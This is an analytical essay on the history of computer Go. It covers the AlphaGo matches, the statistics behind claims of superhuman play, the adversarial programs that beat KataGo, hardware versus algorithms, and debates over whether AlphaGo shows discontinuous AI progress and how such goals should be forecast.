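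It is less clear whether the move won the game. *‘알파고 아버지’가 꼽은 전설의 수 ‘37수’…“알파고 대국, AGI 촉진 불꽃*, a Kyunghyang Shinmun article on Hassabis's anniversary post of March 2026, says the move proved decisive. But An Younggil, an 8-dan professional who analysed the game at the time, thought Lee's reply was excellent and that the lead changed hands several times afterwards. Lee himself never felt he was ahead.

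AlphaGo won the third game too, and with it the match. In the fourth, Lee took firm territory along the edges and let AlphaGo build a loose framework of stones around the centre. If AlphaGo had turned the whole framework into territory, Lee would have lost. With move 78, he wedged a stone between two black stones in the middle of the framework. This threatened to cut it in more than one place, AlphaGo's answer did not deal with all the threats, and the framework collapsed. Later analysis found a reply that would have defended the framework, so the move worked partly because AlphaGo missed it.

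Hassabis said the program's estimate of its winning chances was still about 70% at move 79 and collapsed only around move 87. According to SMARTmania, AlphaGo put the chance of Lee's move at 1 in 10,000, the same as for move 37. This probably explains the blunder, because a search spends very little time on what follows a move with such a low probability.

Lee played White in the game he won. He asked to play Black in the last game because a win with Black would be worth more, but he lost after 280 moves.

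### What a score of 4–1 can show

AlphaGo had now met the second target, beating a top professional in a match. But five games are too few to measure strength precisely. If two players are equally strong, a given player will win 4–1 or better 19% of the time. AlphaGo's win rate of 80% corresponds to a lead of 241 Elo points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 28% to 99.5%, so AlphaGo could have been anywhere from 160 points weaker than Lee to 920 points stronger.

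Someone who considered every possible win rate equally likely before the match should have been 89% sure after it that AlphaGo was stronger than Lee, but only 3% sure that it would beat him in at least 95% of games, the standard for the third target. Lee was also ranked below Ke Jie, the world's highest-ranked player by then.

The improvement since October is more striking, though the estimate is just as uncertain. A lead of about 240 points over Lee puts the March version near 3,740, almost 600 points above the version that played Fan. At 230 points per dan, AlphaGo gained about two and a half dan in five months, while earlier Go programs had gained about one dan a year on average.

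### Master, Ke Jie and AlphaGo Zero

Much better evidence came around the turn of 2017, when a new version played fast games on Asian Go servers under the name Master. It won all 60 games against opponents who included many of the best professionals. A program with a 95% chance of winning each game would win 60 in a row only 4.6% of the time, so Master's true win rate was probably above 95%. The result is just enough to meet the third target in fast games. The time limits may have helped the program, and most opponents had little chance to study it.

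In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie 3–0 in slower games. An equally strong player would do that one time in eight, so the score adds little statistical evidence of AlphaGo's strength, but it shows that AlphaGo could beat the top-ranked player without a fast clock. Ke Jie's half-point loss in the first game does not show that he came close to winning, because AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning and ignored the margin. Scientific American explains that it would choose a 90% chance of winning by two stones over an 85% chance of winning by 50.

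AlphaGo Zero followed in October 2017 and learned without human games. Before the Lee match, Brundage had written that nobody could say how much of AlphaGo's strength depended on its archive of expert play. AlphaGo Zero started with random weights and the rules. A single network supplied both the move probabilities and the estimate of who would win, and the search used no playouts. After self-play games, the training program adjusted the network to give more probability to the moves the search had favoured and to predict the winners more accurately. A better network made the search stronger, which produced better moves for the network to learn from.

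After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none. With longer training, it beat the 2017 version by 89 to 11. Human games had therefore helped DeepMind get started, but it no longer needed them once it had a better training method.

### Why AI Impacts chose 2017

AI Impacts, a research project that collects evidence on AI progress, dates superhuman play to 2017. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, points out that beating Ke Jie in one short match does not prove that AlphaGo was the better player. The October version's 89 to 11 win over the May version, which corresponds to a lead of 363 Elo points, supplies the missing evidence. If the May version would have won more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the October version should win more than half.

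The argument leaves a lot of room for error. A program with an 11% chance in each game would win three in a row about once in 750 attempts. But AlphaGo's 2015 lead over rival programs shrank to perhaps a quarter of its size when it played Fan Hui. If the 363 points shrank in the same way, the May version would have needed to win 37% of its games against Ke Jie. Its 3–0 win and Master's 60 games still make it likely that it could. Grace's standard also requires the program to win only more than half its games against the best human, rather than 95%.

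The calculation's assumption that strength is a single number is harder to check. It implies that if a program beats AlphaGo and AlphaGo beats Ke Jie, the program must also beat Ke Jie. Later experiments found a player for which this reasoning fails completely.

### Programs trained to beat KataGo

KataGo, an open program that David Wu published in 2019, learns from self-play much as AlphaGo Zero's successors did. In 2022 it was the strongest Go program available to the public. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained other programs solely to beat it.

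Wang and colleagues' attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own turns. While searching, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It began against early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win. The first attacker exploited the rules by getting KataGo to pass too soon, while stones that a human would count as dead still stood on the board and spoiled KataGo's territory. They blocked this by forbidding early passes, and the attacker lost its next 1,000 games.

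They then trained a second attacker against the repaired program. This attacker lures KataGo into building a ring of connected stones around a small enemy group, and meanwhile surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo often estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until one move before the attacker captures the whole ring. A human amateur would see the danger much earlier.

With 4,096 visits (simulations per move), KataGo is much stronger than any human, but it lost 97% of its games to this attacker. With 10 million visits, which take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, it still lost 36 games out of 50. The attacker beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals, yet almost any club player easily beats the attacker, so no single rating for each player can describe all three results.

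Training the attacker took 14% as much computation as training KataGo, the equivalent of about six years on one graphics processor. Its method was much easier to copy. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on KGS without a computer's help. He won even after giving the bot nine handicap stones. Other people have since used the method against Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and FineArt, so the weakness is not unique to KataGo.

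AlphaGo probably had weaknesses that a trained attacker could exploit, but DeepMind never released it, and nobody has tested such an attacker against the versions that beat Lee and Ke Jie. Wang and colleagues cite a related experiment in which a trained attacker won 65% of its games against a copy of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, using 800 visits.

### Three defences

From December 2022 KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. This soon made KataGo almost immune to the original attacker, but after further training the attacker won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence on later versions of KataGo in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They also tested a second defence, alternately training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. The defender learned to beat every attacker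 it had trained against, but not the next one.

| Defence | Attack | Visits per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | new ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | tricking KataGo into giving up two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 version | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
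| Nine rounds of attack and defence | attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

The third defence replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which does not build up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. Ring attacks beat that too. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the more likely cause, because a program that plays only against itself may never learn to judge positions that its own style avoids. In the peer-reviewed version of April 2025, they still conclude that none of the three defences withstands an attacker trained specifically against it. The defences did make attacks require more computation, and the attackers' win rates against well-defended versions with a lot of search are well below the original 97%.

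The finding affects the third target but not the first two, since AlphaGo did beat a professional and then a champion. The best programs are reliably stronger than every human who plays normal Go, but a person who knows the trick can beat some of them most of the time. As with Handtalk in 1998, the result depends on whether the opponent has studied the program's faults, but KataGo's fault was much harder to find. Professionals used KataGo for three years without exploiting it, as far as Wang and colleagues know.

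### Normal play ten years later

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul to mark the anniversary of Lee's match. He took two handicap stones. Before the match Shin said that beating AI in an even game was "currently impossible", according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*, and put his chances at about 10% even with the handicap. He lost the first game after his estimated winning chance had passed 99%, then won the next two by 4½ and 11½ points. In the deciding game he played for territory and avoided complicated fights.

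The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that some analysts had thought a human might need six stones, so a gap of about two is surprisingly small. Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」…囲碁世界1位の申真諝九段、1敗の後に2連勝で逆転* (2026) gives an estimate that the AlphaGo of 2016 would need three stones to play evenly with today's KataGo. Together, these figures would make Shin about a stone stronger than the program that beat Lee. This inference is shaky because it rests on three games and a comparison between programs, but professionals have trained with such programs for most of the past decade. Park Jung-sang, a 9-dan professional who commented on the match, thought that even three stones would have been difficult without this training. Shin was not sure that he could beat KataGo consistently with two.

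## How early the result was, and why

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol eight years before the date implied by Rémi Coulom's estimate of "maybe ten years", and about a year after the date Hiroshi Yamashita had forecast. Trend lines through the match record give dates between those two, depending on when the forecaster drew the line.

| Yardstick | Date it gave | AlphaGo's win in March 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Coulom's guess, March 2014 | 2024 | 8 years early |
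| Handicap record to March 2015 | October 2019 | 3.6 years early |
| Handicap record to March 2014 | February 2018 | 1.9 years early |
| Hsu's limit, October 2007 | by October 2017 | inside the limit |
| Yamashita's forecast, 2011 | 2015 | about a year late |
| Handicap record to March 2012 | September 2014 | 1.5 years late |

The trend lines drawn in 2014 and 2015 are probably the fairest basis for judging how early AlphaGo was, because they use what people could see shortly before the match. By that measure, AlphaGo was two to four years early. But both lines project when programs would equal veterans such as Takemiya, and if Lee was one stone stronger than those veterans, AlphaGo was three to five years early.

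Coulom made his guess in the same month as the game that ends the 2014 line, so the two can be compared directly. The line reaches parity six years before his date. So about six of the eight years between AlphaGo and his date come from Coulom expecting slower progress than the average since 2008, and only about two from AlphaGo beating that average. An explanation of AlphaGo's success has to account for roughly two to four of the eight years.

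### The other programs in 2016 and 2017

Another way to measure the lead is to see how long AlphaGo's rivals took to reach the same targets. These are the main games against professionals that computer-go.info lists for them after the announcement of January 2016:

| Date | Program | Professional | Handicap stones | Games won by the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | Zen | Atsushi Ida, 8p | 4 | 1 of 1 |
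| March 2016 | Zen | Kobayashi Koichi, 9p | 3 | 1 of 1 |
| March 2016 | Darkforest | Kobayashi Koichi, 9p | 3 | 0 of 1 |
| June 2016 | Crazy Stone | Hajin Lee, 3p | none | 0 of 1 |
| June 2016 | Zen | Yoko Takemiya, 6p | 2 | 1 of 1 |
| July 2016 | Zen | Chou Chun-Hsun, 9p | 3 | 1 of 1 |
| July 2016 | Zen | Chou Chun-Hsun, 9p; Chou Ping-Chiang, 6p; Cho Hye-yeon, 9p | 2 | 2 of 3 |
| August 2016 | Zen | Chou Chun-Hsun, 9p | 2 | 0 of 1 |
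| late 2016 | Zen | Cho Chikun, 9p | none | 1 of 3 |
| late 2016 | Zen | Yongil Ha, 6p | none | 1 of 1 |
| March 2017 | Fine Art | Ichiriki Ryo, 7p | none | 1 of 1 |
| March 2017 | DeepZenGo | Ichiriki Ryo, 7p | none | 1 of 1 |
| July 2017 | Zen | Chou Chun-Hsun, 9p | none | 2 of 2 |

(DeepZenGo is the version of Zen that the Japanese company Dwango supported. Fine Art is a Chinese program.)

Chou Chun-Hsun is the most useful opponent for measuring Zen's progress because he played it in four different years. With four stones, Zen beat him in 2012 and lost to him in 2015. In July 2016 it beat him with three stones but lost with two, and it lost to him again in August. A year later it won both their even games. Zen therefore gained roughly four stones in two years, after gaining nothing in the previous three. These are single games, but other results are consistent with them. In July 2016 Zen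 also gave two stones to three amateurs of about 6 dan and won every time. By Wedd's rules, that fits a strength of 7½ dan, which would give Zen an even chance against a 9p when taking two stones.

Zen's equipment probably does not explain its loss in August. It ran that day without a graphics card or a value network, but Chou had already beaten it at the same handicap in July.

Zen's first even win over a 9p came about a year after AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, more than a year before the date on the 2014 line and almost three years before the date on the 2015 line. Zen's programmers had funding from Dwango, and from 28 January 2016 they could read how AlphaGo worked. We therefore can't conclude from this win that AlphaGo brought the event forward by only about a year, or that neural networks would have beaten the trend without it. An experimental version of Zen had reached the 7-dan range on KGS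 before the AlphaGo paper appeared, and Zen beat Kobayashi only eight weeks after it, so the first stone or so of the gain probably owed little to AlphaGo, but the rest may have owed a lot. Late 2016 is the earliest plausible date for an even win without AlphaGo's example, and the true date could be a year or two later.

### AlphaGo on one graphics card and on 280

Brundage thought much of AlphaGo's lead came from its hardware. He based this on tests in which Silver and colleagues ran the October 2015 program on different machines at two seconds a move. The last column gives the distance to Crazy Stone, AlphaGo's strongest rival in their tournament.

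| Graphics cards | Processors | Elo rating | Points above Crazy Stone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 2,181 | 252 |
| 2 | 48 | 2,738 | 809 |
| 4 | 48 | 2,850 | 921 |
| 8 | 48 | 2,890 | 961 |
| 64 | 428 | 2,937 | 1,008 |
| 112 | 764 | 3,079 | 1,150 |
| 176 | 1,202 | 3,140 | 1,211 |
| 280 | 1,920 | 3,168 | 1,239 |

On one card, Brundage wrote, AlphaGo would be only slightly above Crazy Stone and Zen, and perhaps not above the newest version of Zen at all. The gap of 252 points means winning 81% of games, or a little more than one dan. (The rival programs had five seconds a move in their tournament. The paper gives the eight-card version 2,890 under both time limits, so comparisons between the two sets of tests are approximate.)

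His reading depends heavily on the first row. Going from one card to two added 557 points, more than all later increases up to 280 cards combined. A plausible reason is that 40 search threads had to share a single card that was running both networks, and spent much of their time with stale or missing evaluations. With a second card, AlphaGo was already about three and a half dan above Crazy Stone, so most of its lead over other programs didn't require a cluster, only a machine that a university group could have put together.

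The cluster helped much less, adding 278 points over about five doublings, from 8 cards to 280, or some 54 points per doubling. Adding search threads on the single machine also helped less as their number grew. Going from one thread to two added 190 points, and going from 16 to 32 added 89.

Beating some professional, the first of the three targets, may not have required the cluster either. Fan Hui's rating on this scale is 2,908, about the same as the eight-card machine's, so that machine could have won a game or two against him but would have been unlikely to win all five.

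### Better methods or more computing power

If Crazy Stone had run on the 1,202 processors that AlphaGo used against Fan Hui, instead of 32, its hardware would have doubled a little over five times. At the 100 points per doubling measured for MoGo, that would add about 520 points and bring its rating to 2,450, still almost 700 points below AlphaGo's. The true gain would probably be smaller, because programs of this kind scaled badly across clusters. More hardware for the old methods therefore explains less than half of the difference in rating.

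The opposite test is to keep the machine and take away the methods. Switching off AlphaGo's networks lowered its rating by 1,433 points, from 2,890 to 1,457, on the same eight-card machine. Keeping the networks but removing seven of the eight graphics cards lowered it by 709 points. The two losses add up to more than twice AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone, so they can't be shares of that lead. Graphics cards are useless to a program without networks, and the networks are too slow to help much without graphics cards, so it makes no sense to ask what percentage each contributed.

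Hardware does help to explain why nobody had done this earlier. Brundage suggested that the project may only have become worthwhile around 2015, and that the same algorithms would not have produced a superhuman program ten or twenty years before. A rough calculation supports him on the twenty years. If processor power doubles every two years, as computer-go.info assumes, computers in 2005 were about 32 times slower. The final training of AlphaGo's networks, which took 29 days, would have taken two and a half years in 2005 and 81 years in 1995. Play was a smaller problem than training, since a 2005 cluster as large as AlphaGo's would have been about as fast as the single machine of 2015, which played near Fan Hui's level. With the right ideas, a well-funded laboratory willing to wait might therefore have produced a professional-strength program some years earlier, though this ignores failed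 attempts, each of which would also have taken years to train.

Brundage also pointed out that varying the hardware alone moved the program's rating from 2,200 to well over 3,000, or from strong amateur to professional. He thought that if DeepMind had started ten or twenty years later with the same algorithms, its first version might have gone from amateur to superhuman in one leap. On this view, computing power grows smoothly, and part of the suddenness comes from when somebody decides to use it.

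AlphaGo Zero later provided some evidence that methods mattered more than hardware during play. It ran on 4 of Google's TPU chips, compared with 48 for the version that beat Lee, and won all 100 games between them. But AI Impacts' *Interpreting AI compute trends* estimates very roughly that the computation for training AlphaGo Zero cost $10 million, including experiments before the final run. No similar estimate exists for the 2015 and 2016 versions.

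### People and money

The AlphaGo paper by Silver and colleagues had twenty authors, while Zen had two programmers. According to the paper's contribution statement, twelve people worked on the neural networks, eight on the search and four on the software that tested the results, with some people in more than one group.

By October 2015 Yoji Ojima had worked on Zen for about ten years and Hideki Kato for about six, which is about 16 person-years if both worked on it full time. Fifteen to twenty people worked on AlphaGo for two years, which is 30 to 40 person-years on the same generous assumption. So DeepMind put in about twice the labour in a fifth of the time. It also had people who knew the field, including Aja Huang, who had written the Go program Erica, and David Silver, who had worked on computer Go for years.

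Darkforest is the nearest thing to a test of whether a team of two with networks and good hardware would have been enough. Two people at Facebook, with dozens of graphics cards, took it to 5 dan in about eight months. That is very fast, but it only brought Darkforest level with the existing programs, not four stones past them. Besides being a smaller team than DeepMind's, they had much less time and no value network. Their result fits the idea that networks alone were enough to catch up with Zen and that going further took a larger effort, but it doesn't show that two programmers with two more years would have failed.

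Money had been scarce in computer Go because the prizes were too small to justify the spending needed to win them. The largest ever offered for beating a top professional, the Ing Foundation's, was worth about $1.4 million and expired in 2000. If AI Impacts' estimate is right, AlphaGo Zero's computation alone cost about seven times as much. A company had to want the result for other reasons, as Google evidently did.

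Brundage finds the achievement less impressive because of all this. He would expect a large group of very able people with a lot of equipment to make some progress on a problem. He would have been more impressed if DeepMind had applied its existing Atari learning program to Go unchanged and got the same result.

### Game records

AlphaGo's policy network learned from 160,000 games by strong players on KGS. Brundage wondered whether this collection had given DeepMind an advantage, but he had not checked what its rivals used. They had similar data. Clark and Storkey trained on about as many games, and Crazy Stone had learned patterns from expert games since 2007 or earlier. If game records had been all that earlier programs lacked, several programs would have broken through at about the same time.

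Human games may still have affected the date, since the 2015 design would have had no starting point for its policy network or for self-play without them. In October 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues showed in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that a program can do without human games, but they used a different training method. Human games saved DeepMind perhaps a year or two, and they were available to everyone.

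### Forecasters and the small-team trend

The remaining explanation is that the surprise came from the forecasts rather than the program. Anyone who extrapolated from the past progress of Go programs was predicting what small teams would achieve, and then a large company joined in.

This is true of the years after 2012, but it doesn't explain why Coulom's guess was so late, since the small-team average pointed to 2018. Yamashita, who extended the work of small teams in 2011, also came within about a year of the right date.

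Game records don't explain why AlphaGo was ahead of its rivals. The cluster wasn't the main reason either, because AlphaGo already had most of its lead on a machine with two graphics cards. That leaves the networks and the people who built, trained and tuned them. Their effects can't be separated, because the team produced the methods, no other project had both in 2015, and the rivals who later caught up had read the AlphaGo paper. Brundage suggested scaling up Crazy Stone or Zen to a cluster like AlphaGo's, which would at least have replaced the calculation above with a measurement.

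### "Faster than trend"

The day Google announced AlphaGo, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, wrote on Facebook that the result was at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go. He added that the AlphaGo paper made the same point. He took the result as a sign that human-level AI might be nearer than people thought.

Silver and colleagues say that people previously "believed" the feat to be at least a decade away. This describes what people expected, and the paper contains no series of results over time and no projection. It cites three sources for the statement: a survey by Schaeffer from 2000, one by Müller from 2002, and the 2014 *Wired* article with Coulom's guess. A decade from 2000 or 2002 had already passed when AlphaGo played Fan Hui, so only the *Wired* article can support the claim for 2015.

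Go programs had been improving along a trend, and measured in stones, the result came two to four years ahead of it. Yudkowsky debated this in 2021 with Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expects AI to improve fairly steadily. In the transcript by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano starts from programs of 4 to 5 dan in 2012 and a past rate of one stone a year. He puts the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui four or five stones higher, and attributes one of those stones to the extra hardware it used during play. By this count, beating the best human was only slightly ahead of schedule. He thought that one expert's very bad forecast should not count for so much.

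Yudkowsky distrusted the unit because someone looking back could try different scales until one made the past look predictable. He asked what progress in chess would look like if people measured it in pawns of handicap. He also doubted that the programs of 2012 had really been 5 dan, except perhaps in fast games.

The evidence is against his second point. The best programs also performed at about 5 dan in the even games against Franz-Josef Dickhut, in which each player had an hour. The point about scales is stronger, because a stone is worth more Elo at higher levels, but allowing for this moved the 2012 projection by only eight months. Christiano also replied that by "stone" he meant a fixed 230 Elo points, and that the graph he relied on was made before AlphaGo.

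### Measuring the lead in Elo

AlphaGo looks earlier when progress is measured in Elo, and later versions look much earlier still. Christiano put past progress at 200 points a year. The strongest program in the 2017 paper was about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012. At his rate, that is 16 years of progress in about five, which put the program 11 years ahead of schedule. (He calls it AlphaZero, but the paper he links to describes AlphaGo Zero.) He subtracted at least two years for hardware, and some more because games between related programs exaggerate differences in strength. His estimate of how early the program was rose from about five years to between seven and nine, and in a later note to about ten. He also admitted understating how much of the gap lay below Lee Sedol's level.

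The same method also applies to the versions that played the two matches. If Crazy Stone's rating of 1,929 represents the programs of March 2012, steady progress would have reached about 2,640 by October 2015 and 2,730 by March 2016. The version that beat Fan Hui was rated 3,140, two and a half years ahead of that pace, and the version that beat Lee was rated about 3,740, five years ahead.

These leads are too large, because the scale puts Fan Hui 979 points above Crazy Stone, while the handicap matches suggest a gap of one or two stones, or 230 to 460 points. Correcting for that shortens the leads by between 2.5 and nearly 4 years. The lead against Lee is then between 1 and 2.5 years, close to the lower end of the estimate in stones.

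So Yudkowsky's decade is roughly right for AlphaGo Zero but wrong for the program he was writing about. DeepMind's program happened to play Lee early in a period of very fast improvement. Christiano himself says the match was as close as it was because AlphaGo was still a prototype. He didn't find it odd that a prototype won, because more engineering had gone into it than into any earlier Go program.

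### Was there a jump inside DeepMind?

Progress that looks sudden in the public record might have been gradual for the people doing the work. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, a page of notes on the dispute, asks how many designs DeepMind went through and how good its second-best attempt was. If DeepMind discarded many versions of intermediate strength, the jump was partly a result of what it chose to publish.

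DeepMind has not released such a history, but a few ratings can be dated. The program in the paper of December 2014 was about as strong as Pachi, which has a rating of 1,298 on the scale used here. AlphaGo reached 3,140 ten months later and about 3,740 five months after that. In tests of AlphaGo with parts removed, a version with a policy network and playouts but no value network had a rating of 2,416. This was the same basic design as in December 2014, so more than a thousand points came from improving that design and running it on better hardware. The value network then added 474. That looks more like quick, steady work than one decisive idea, though with only four or five ratings, we can't rule out a jump between them.

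### What kind of field Go was

Yudkowsky (2017) returned to the subject in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*. The debate was his long argument with the economist Robin Hanson over whether a single AI project could race ahead of the rest of the world. As Yudkowsky recalls it, Hanson thought an AI's general design mattered less than the knowledge built up in each field and the specialized parts that many companies would develop and sell to one another. On this account, these would keep any one laboratory from pulling far ahead.

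To Yudkowsky, AlphaGo Zero seemed to contradict this. It used none of the Go knowledge humans had built up over centuries, played better without it, and came from one laboratory with a simpler design than its predecessors. In his account, computers had gone from nowhere near beating a professional to far beyond all of them in about two years, and no program had needed to improve its own design to do it. He admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and that he had "lost money betting against the speed of its capability gains". "Nowhere near" is slightly too strong, since programs had been beating 9-dan professionals with a four-stone handicap since 2012, but the speed of progress after 2015 is not in dispute.

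In another passage, which Issawiki quotes, he argues that AlphaGo contained very little that was new in AI, and "yet it broke trends on Go performance". Each of its techniques had forerunners, but a graph of Go strength would not have shown steady progress towards AlphaGo's level. This fits what happened between 2012 and 2015, when the best Go programs did not improve while image recognition improved enormously.

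Hanson replied that one capable system built mostly from one simple tool is little evidence of how much complexity a strong, broad system needs, and that people would have to look at strong, broad systems to find out. As Issawiki puts his view, Go is a narrow technology, unlike a city or a country, which has to do many things well. Even a real jump inside DeepMind would not trouble him. But in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that examples of big, lumpy innovations that made a large difference to a system's performance could change his mind. AlphaGo's policy network, worth 813 points to the full program, looks like one. He and Yudkowsky therefore disagree about whether a lumpy innovation in Go is evidence about lumpy innovations elsewhere.

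Christiano's answer depends more on investment than on narrowness. In the discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he says DeepMind could make so much progress because people had put extremely little into playing better Go. In a neglected field, one serious effort can make many improvements at once. As a technology becomes valuable, more people work on it and find the improvements one at a time, so progress becomes smoother. He expects AI as a whole to behave like an industry of this kind. Yudkowsky replied that anyone who likes smooth graphs can find industries that have them, and that AI might become important before it became an industry.

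Chess could help test Christiano's account, because programmers had put far more work into chess than into Go. If he is right, neural networks should have caused a smaller jump in chess ratings than in Go ratings. Christiano asked Yudkowsky what he expected the chess graph to show, and Yudkowsky guessed that there would be one jump for Deep Blue and another for DeepMind's programs. Neither claimed to know how big the second jump was.

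The record before 2016 fits Christiano's description of a neglected field quite well. Programmers worked in pairs, prizes were small, and rapid progress from 2006 to 2012 was followed by more than three years with very little. But if fields like this progress in bursts, a steady gain of one stone a year was never a safe forecast for Go, and being "slightly ahead of schedule" is less significant than he suggests.

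## Go as one observation of how long an AI goal takes

A forecaster who has no record of partial progress to extrapolate from can still look at how long similar goals took. Go is an obvious case to use because it is one of the few ambitious AI goals with a known beginning and end. It took 29 to 52 years, depending on which dates the forecaster picks.

### Choosing the dates

| Start | Years to the Lee Sedol match, 2016 | Years to the Ke Jie match, 2017 |
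|---|---|---|
| Good's article, 1965 | 51 | 52 |
| Zobrist's program, 1968 | 48 | 49 |
| First Ing contest, 1987 | 29 | 30 |

Counting from Good's article measures how long people had known about the problem. But Good didn't write a program, and years in which almost nobody works on a problem are poor evidence of its difficulty.

Counting from 1968 dates the start of the attempt to the first working program. But Zobrist wrote that program to study pattern recognition, not to beat a champion, and few people worked on Go in the years after him.

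The third start date assumes that a serious attempt needs regular competition and a reward for success, which the Ing Foundation provided. (If the first contest was in 1985, as computer-go.info states, the attempt took 31 years.) This start date leaves out nearly two decades of earlier work that the programmers of 1987 could build on, so it understates how long the job takes from scratch.

The end date matters much less than the start date, because the possible end dates are only one year apart, compared with 22 years for the start dates. The end date is 2016 if the goal was to win a match against a champion, and 2017 if it was to be better than every human in normal play.

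### Slow decades and a fast one

In Grace's account, programs reached the level of a human beginner at some point before 1987, up to 19 years after Zobrist's program, and then took more than 30 years to become superhuman. They probably reached beginner level much sooner, since the British Go Association estimates that Jon Diamond's 1973 program was already at least five grades above a 30-kyu beginner. On that evidence, programs took at most five years to reach beginner level and about 44 more to pass the best players.

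Chess has a similar history. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), the first complete chess program, from 1957, may already have played like a beginner. Programs became superhuman in 2006, when Rybka's rating of 2,902 passed Kasparov's 2,851. That took 49 years, as long as Go took from Zobrist's program to AlphaGo's win over Ke Jie, but the exact match is a coincidence that depends on the end dates used. If the goal is to beat the champion in a match, chess took 40 years and Go 48.

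Progress within the human range was also uneven. Shyu rated Zobrist's program at 31 or 32 kyu, Müller rated the best programs just before 2006 at about 5 kyu, and a 9p equals 9 dan under Wedd's rules. Starting from 31 kyu, programs gained 26 grades in the first 38 years, or 0.7 a year. They gained 13 more in the ten years from UCT to the Lee Sedol match, or 1.3 a year, even though they hardly improved between 2012 and 2015. Programs made a third of their gain in grades, and a larger share of their gain in Elo points, in the last fifth of the time. A forecaster in 2006 who extended the average of the first 38 years would have expected a program to reach 9 dan in 2025.

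### A forecast from elapsed time alone

Suppose a forecaster in 2014 knew only that people had been trying since 1968 without success. The standard tool for such a case is the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. It assumes that every year has the same chance p of success, and that before the first year all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally likely.

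For a given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Averaging over all values of p gives

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^n dp = 1 / (n + 1)

In the same way, the chance of n + m failures in a row is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second result by the first gives the chance of no success in the next m years, after n years without one:

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

The years from 1968 to 2014 passed without success, so n is 46. This gives a chance of success of about 4% within the next two years (1 − 47/49) and about 17.5% within the next ten (1 − 47/57). The chance reaches 50% only after 47 more years, in 2061.

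Under this rule, the wait until even odds of success is always n + 1 years, about as long as the time already spent. Each year of failure therefore moves the even-odds date two years later. Between 2008 and 2012, while programs gained five stones against professionals, the forecast would have moved from 2049 to 2057.

The next table compares the rule with the other forecasts available in March 2014. For the dates from Coulom and the handicap record, its figures are based on a 50% chance of success by the given date and the same chance of success every year.

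| Basis of the forecast | Even odds by | Success within 2 years | Success within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule from 1968 | 2061 | 4% | 17.5% |
| Laplace's rule from 1987 | 2042 | 7% | 26% |
| Laplace's rule from 2006 | 2023 | 18% | 53% |
| Coulom's "maybe ten years" | 2024 | 13% | 50% |
| Handicap record | 2018 | 30% | 83% |

AlphaGo beat Lee two years later. Coulom's guess gave that outcome about three times the probability that the rule gave it from 1968, and the handicap record gave it about seven times as much. (The 30% is probably too generous, because a trend line implies that success is less likely in the first years than close to the projected date.)

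If the count starts with UCT in 2006, the rule gives a date within a year of Coulom's. But the forecaster has to know that Monte Carlo tree search was a fresh start to choose 2006, and the rule is meant to work without such knowledge.

The match record was more informative because it showed how far the programs still had to go and how fast they had been closing the gap. Laplace's rule uses only the fact that nobody had succeeded yet, so it makes no distinction between Handtalk needing 11 handicap stones against trainees in 1997 and Crazy Stone needing four against a 9-dan professional in 2014. Both count as failures.

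A trend line needs a scale with a known end point. Go had one because human players already used ranks and handicaps. But in 1975 there were too few results to draw a line, and a forecaster might have had little to use except elapsed time. Laplace's rule would then have given even odds of success by 1983, 33 years too early.

Forecasters who use more than elapsed time or past frequency have also done better in comparisons on other questions. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts. The site's forecasts did much better than Laplace's rule, though their advantage was smaller on the 56 questions about AI.

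### Davidson's alternative to Laplace's rule

Laplace's rule is much too optimistic at the start of a project. It gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten, so in 1968 it would have given even odds of a champion-level Go program by 1969. Its early forecasts also depend on the unit of time, and counting months instead of years raises the ten-year figure from 91% to 99%. By 2014 the unit hardly mattered, since counting months raised the chance of success within two years only from 4.1% to 4.2%.

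Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, published by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, keeps the reasoning but replaces the assumption that success in the first year is as likely as not. He wanted to estimate when AI would match humans at virtually any cognitive task without costing more than a person. His method has four inputs:

- **Start date.** This is when serious work began, for which he mainly uses 1956.
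- **Trial.** A trial can be a calendar year, an amount of research work or an increase in computing power.
- **First-trial probability.** This is the chance of success on the first trial, before any failures.
- **Virtual successes.** This number sets how firmly the forecaster holds the first estimate. With a higher number, each failure lowers the estimate less.

With one virtual success, the value Davidson uses most, and a first-trial probability of 1/N, the chance of no success in the next m trials after n failures is

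(N + n − 1) / (N + n + m − 1)

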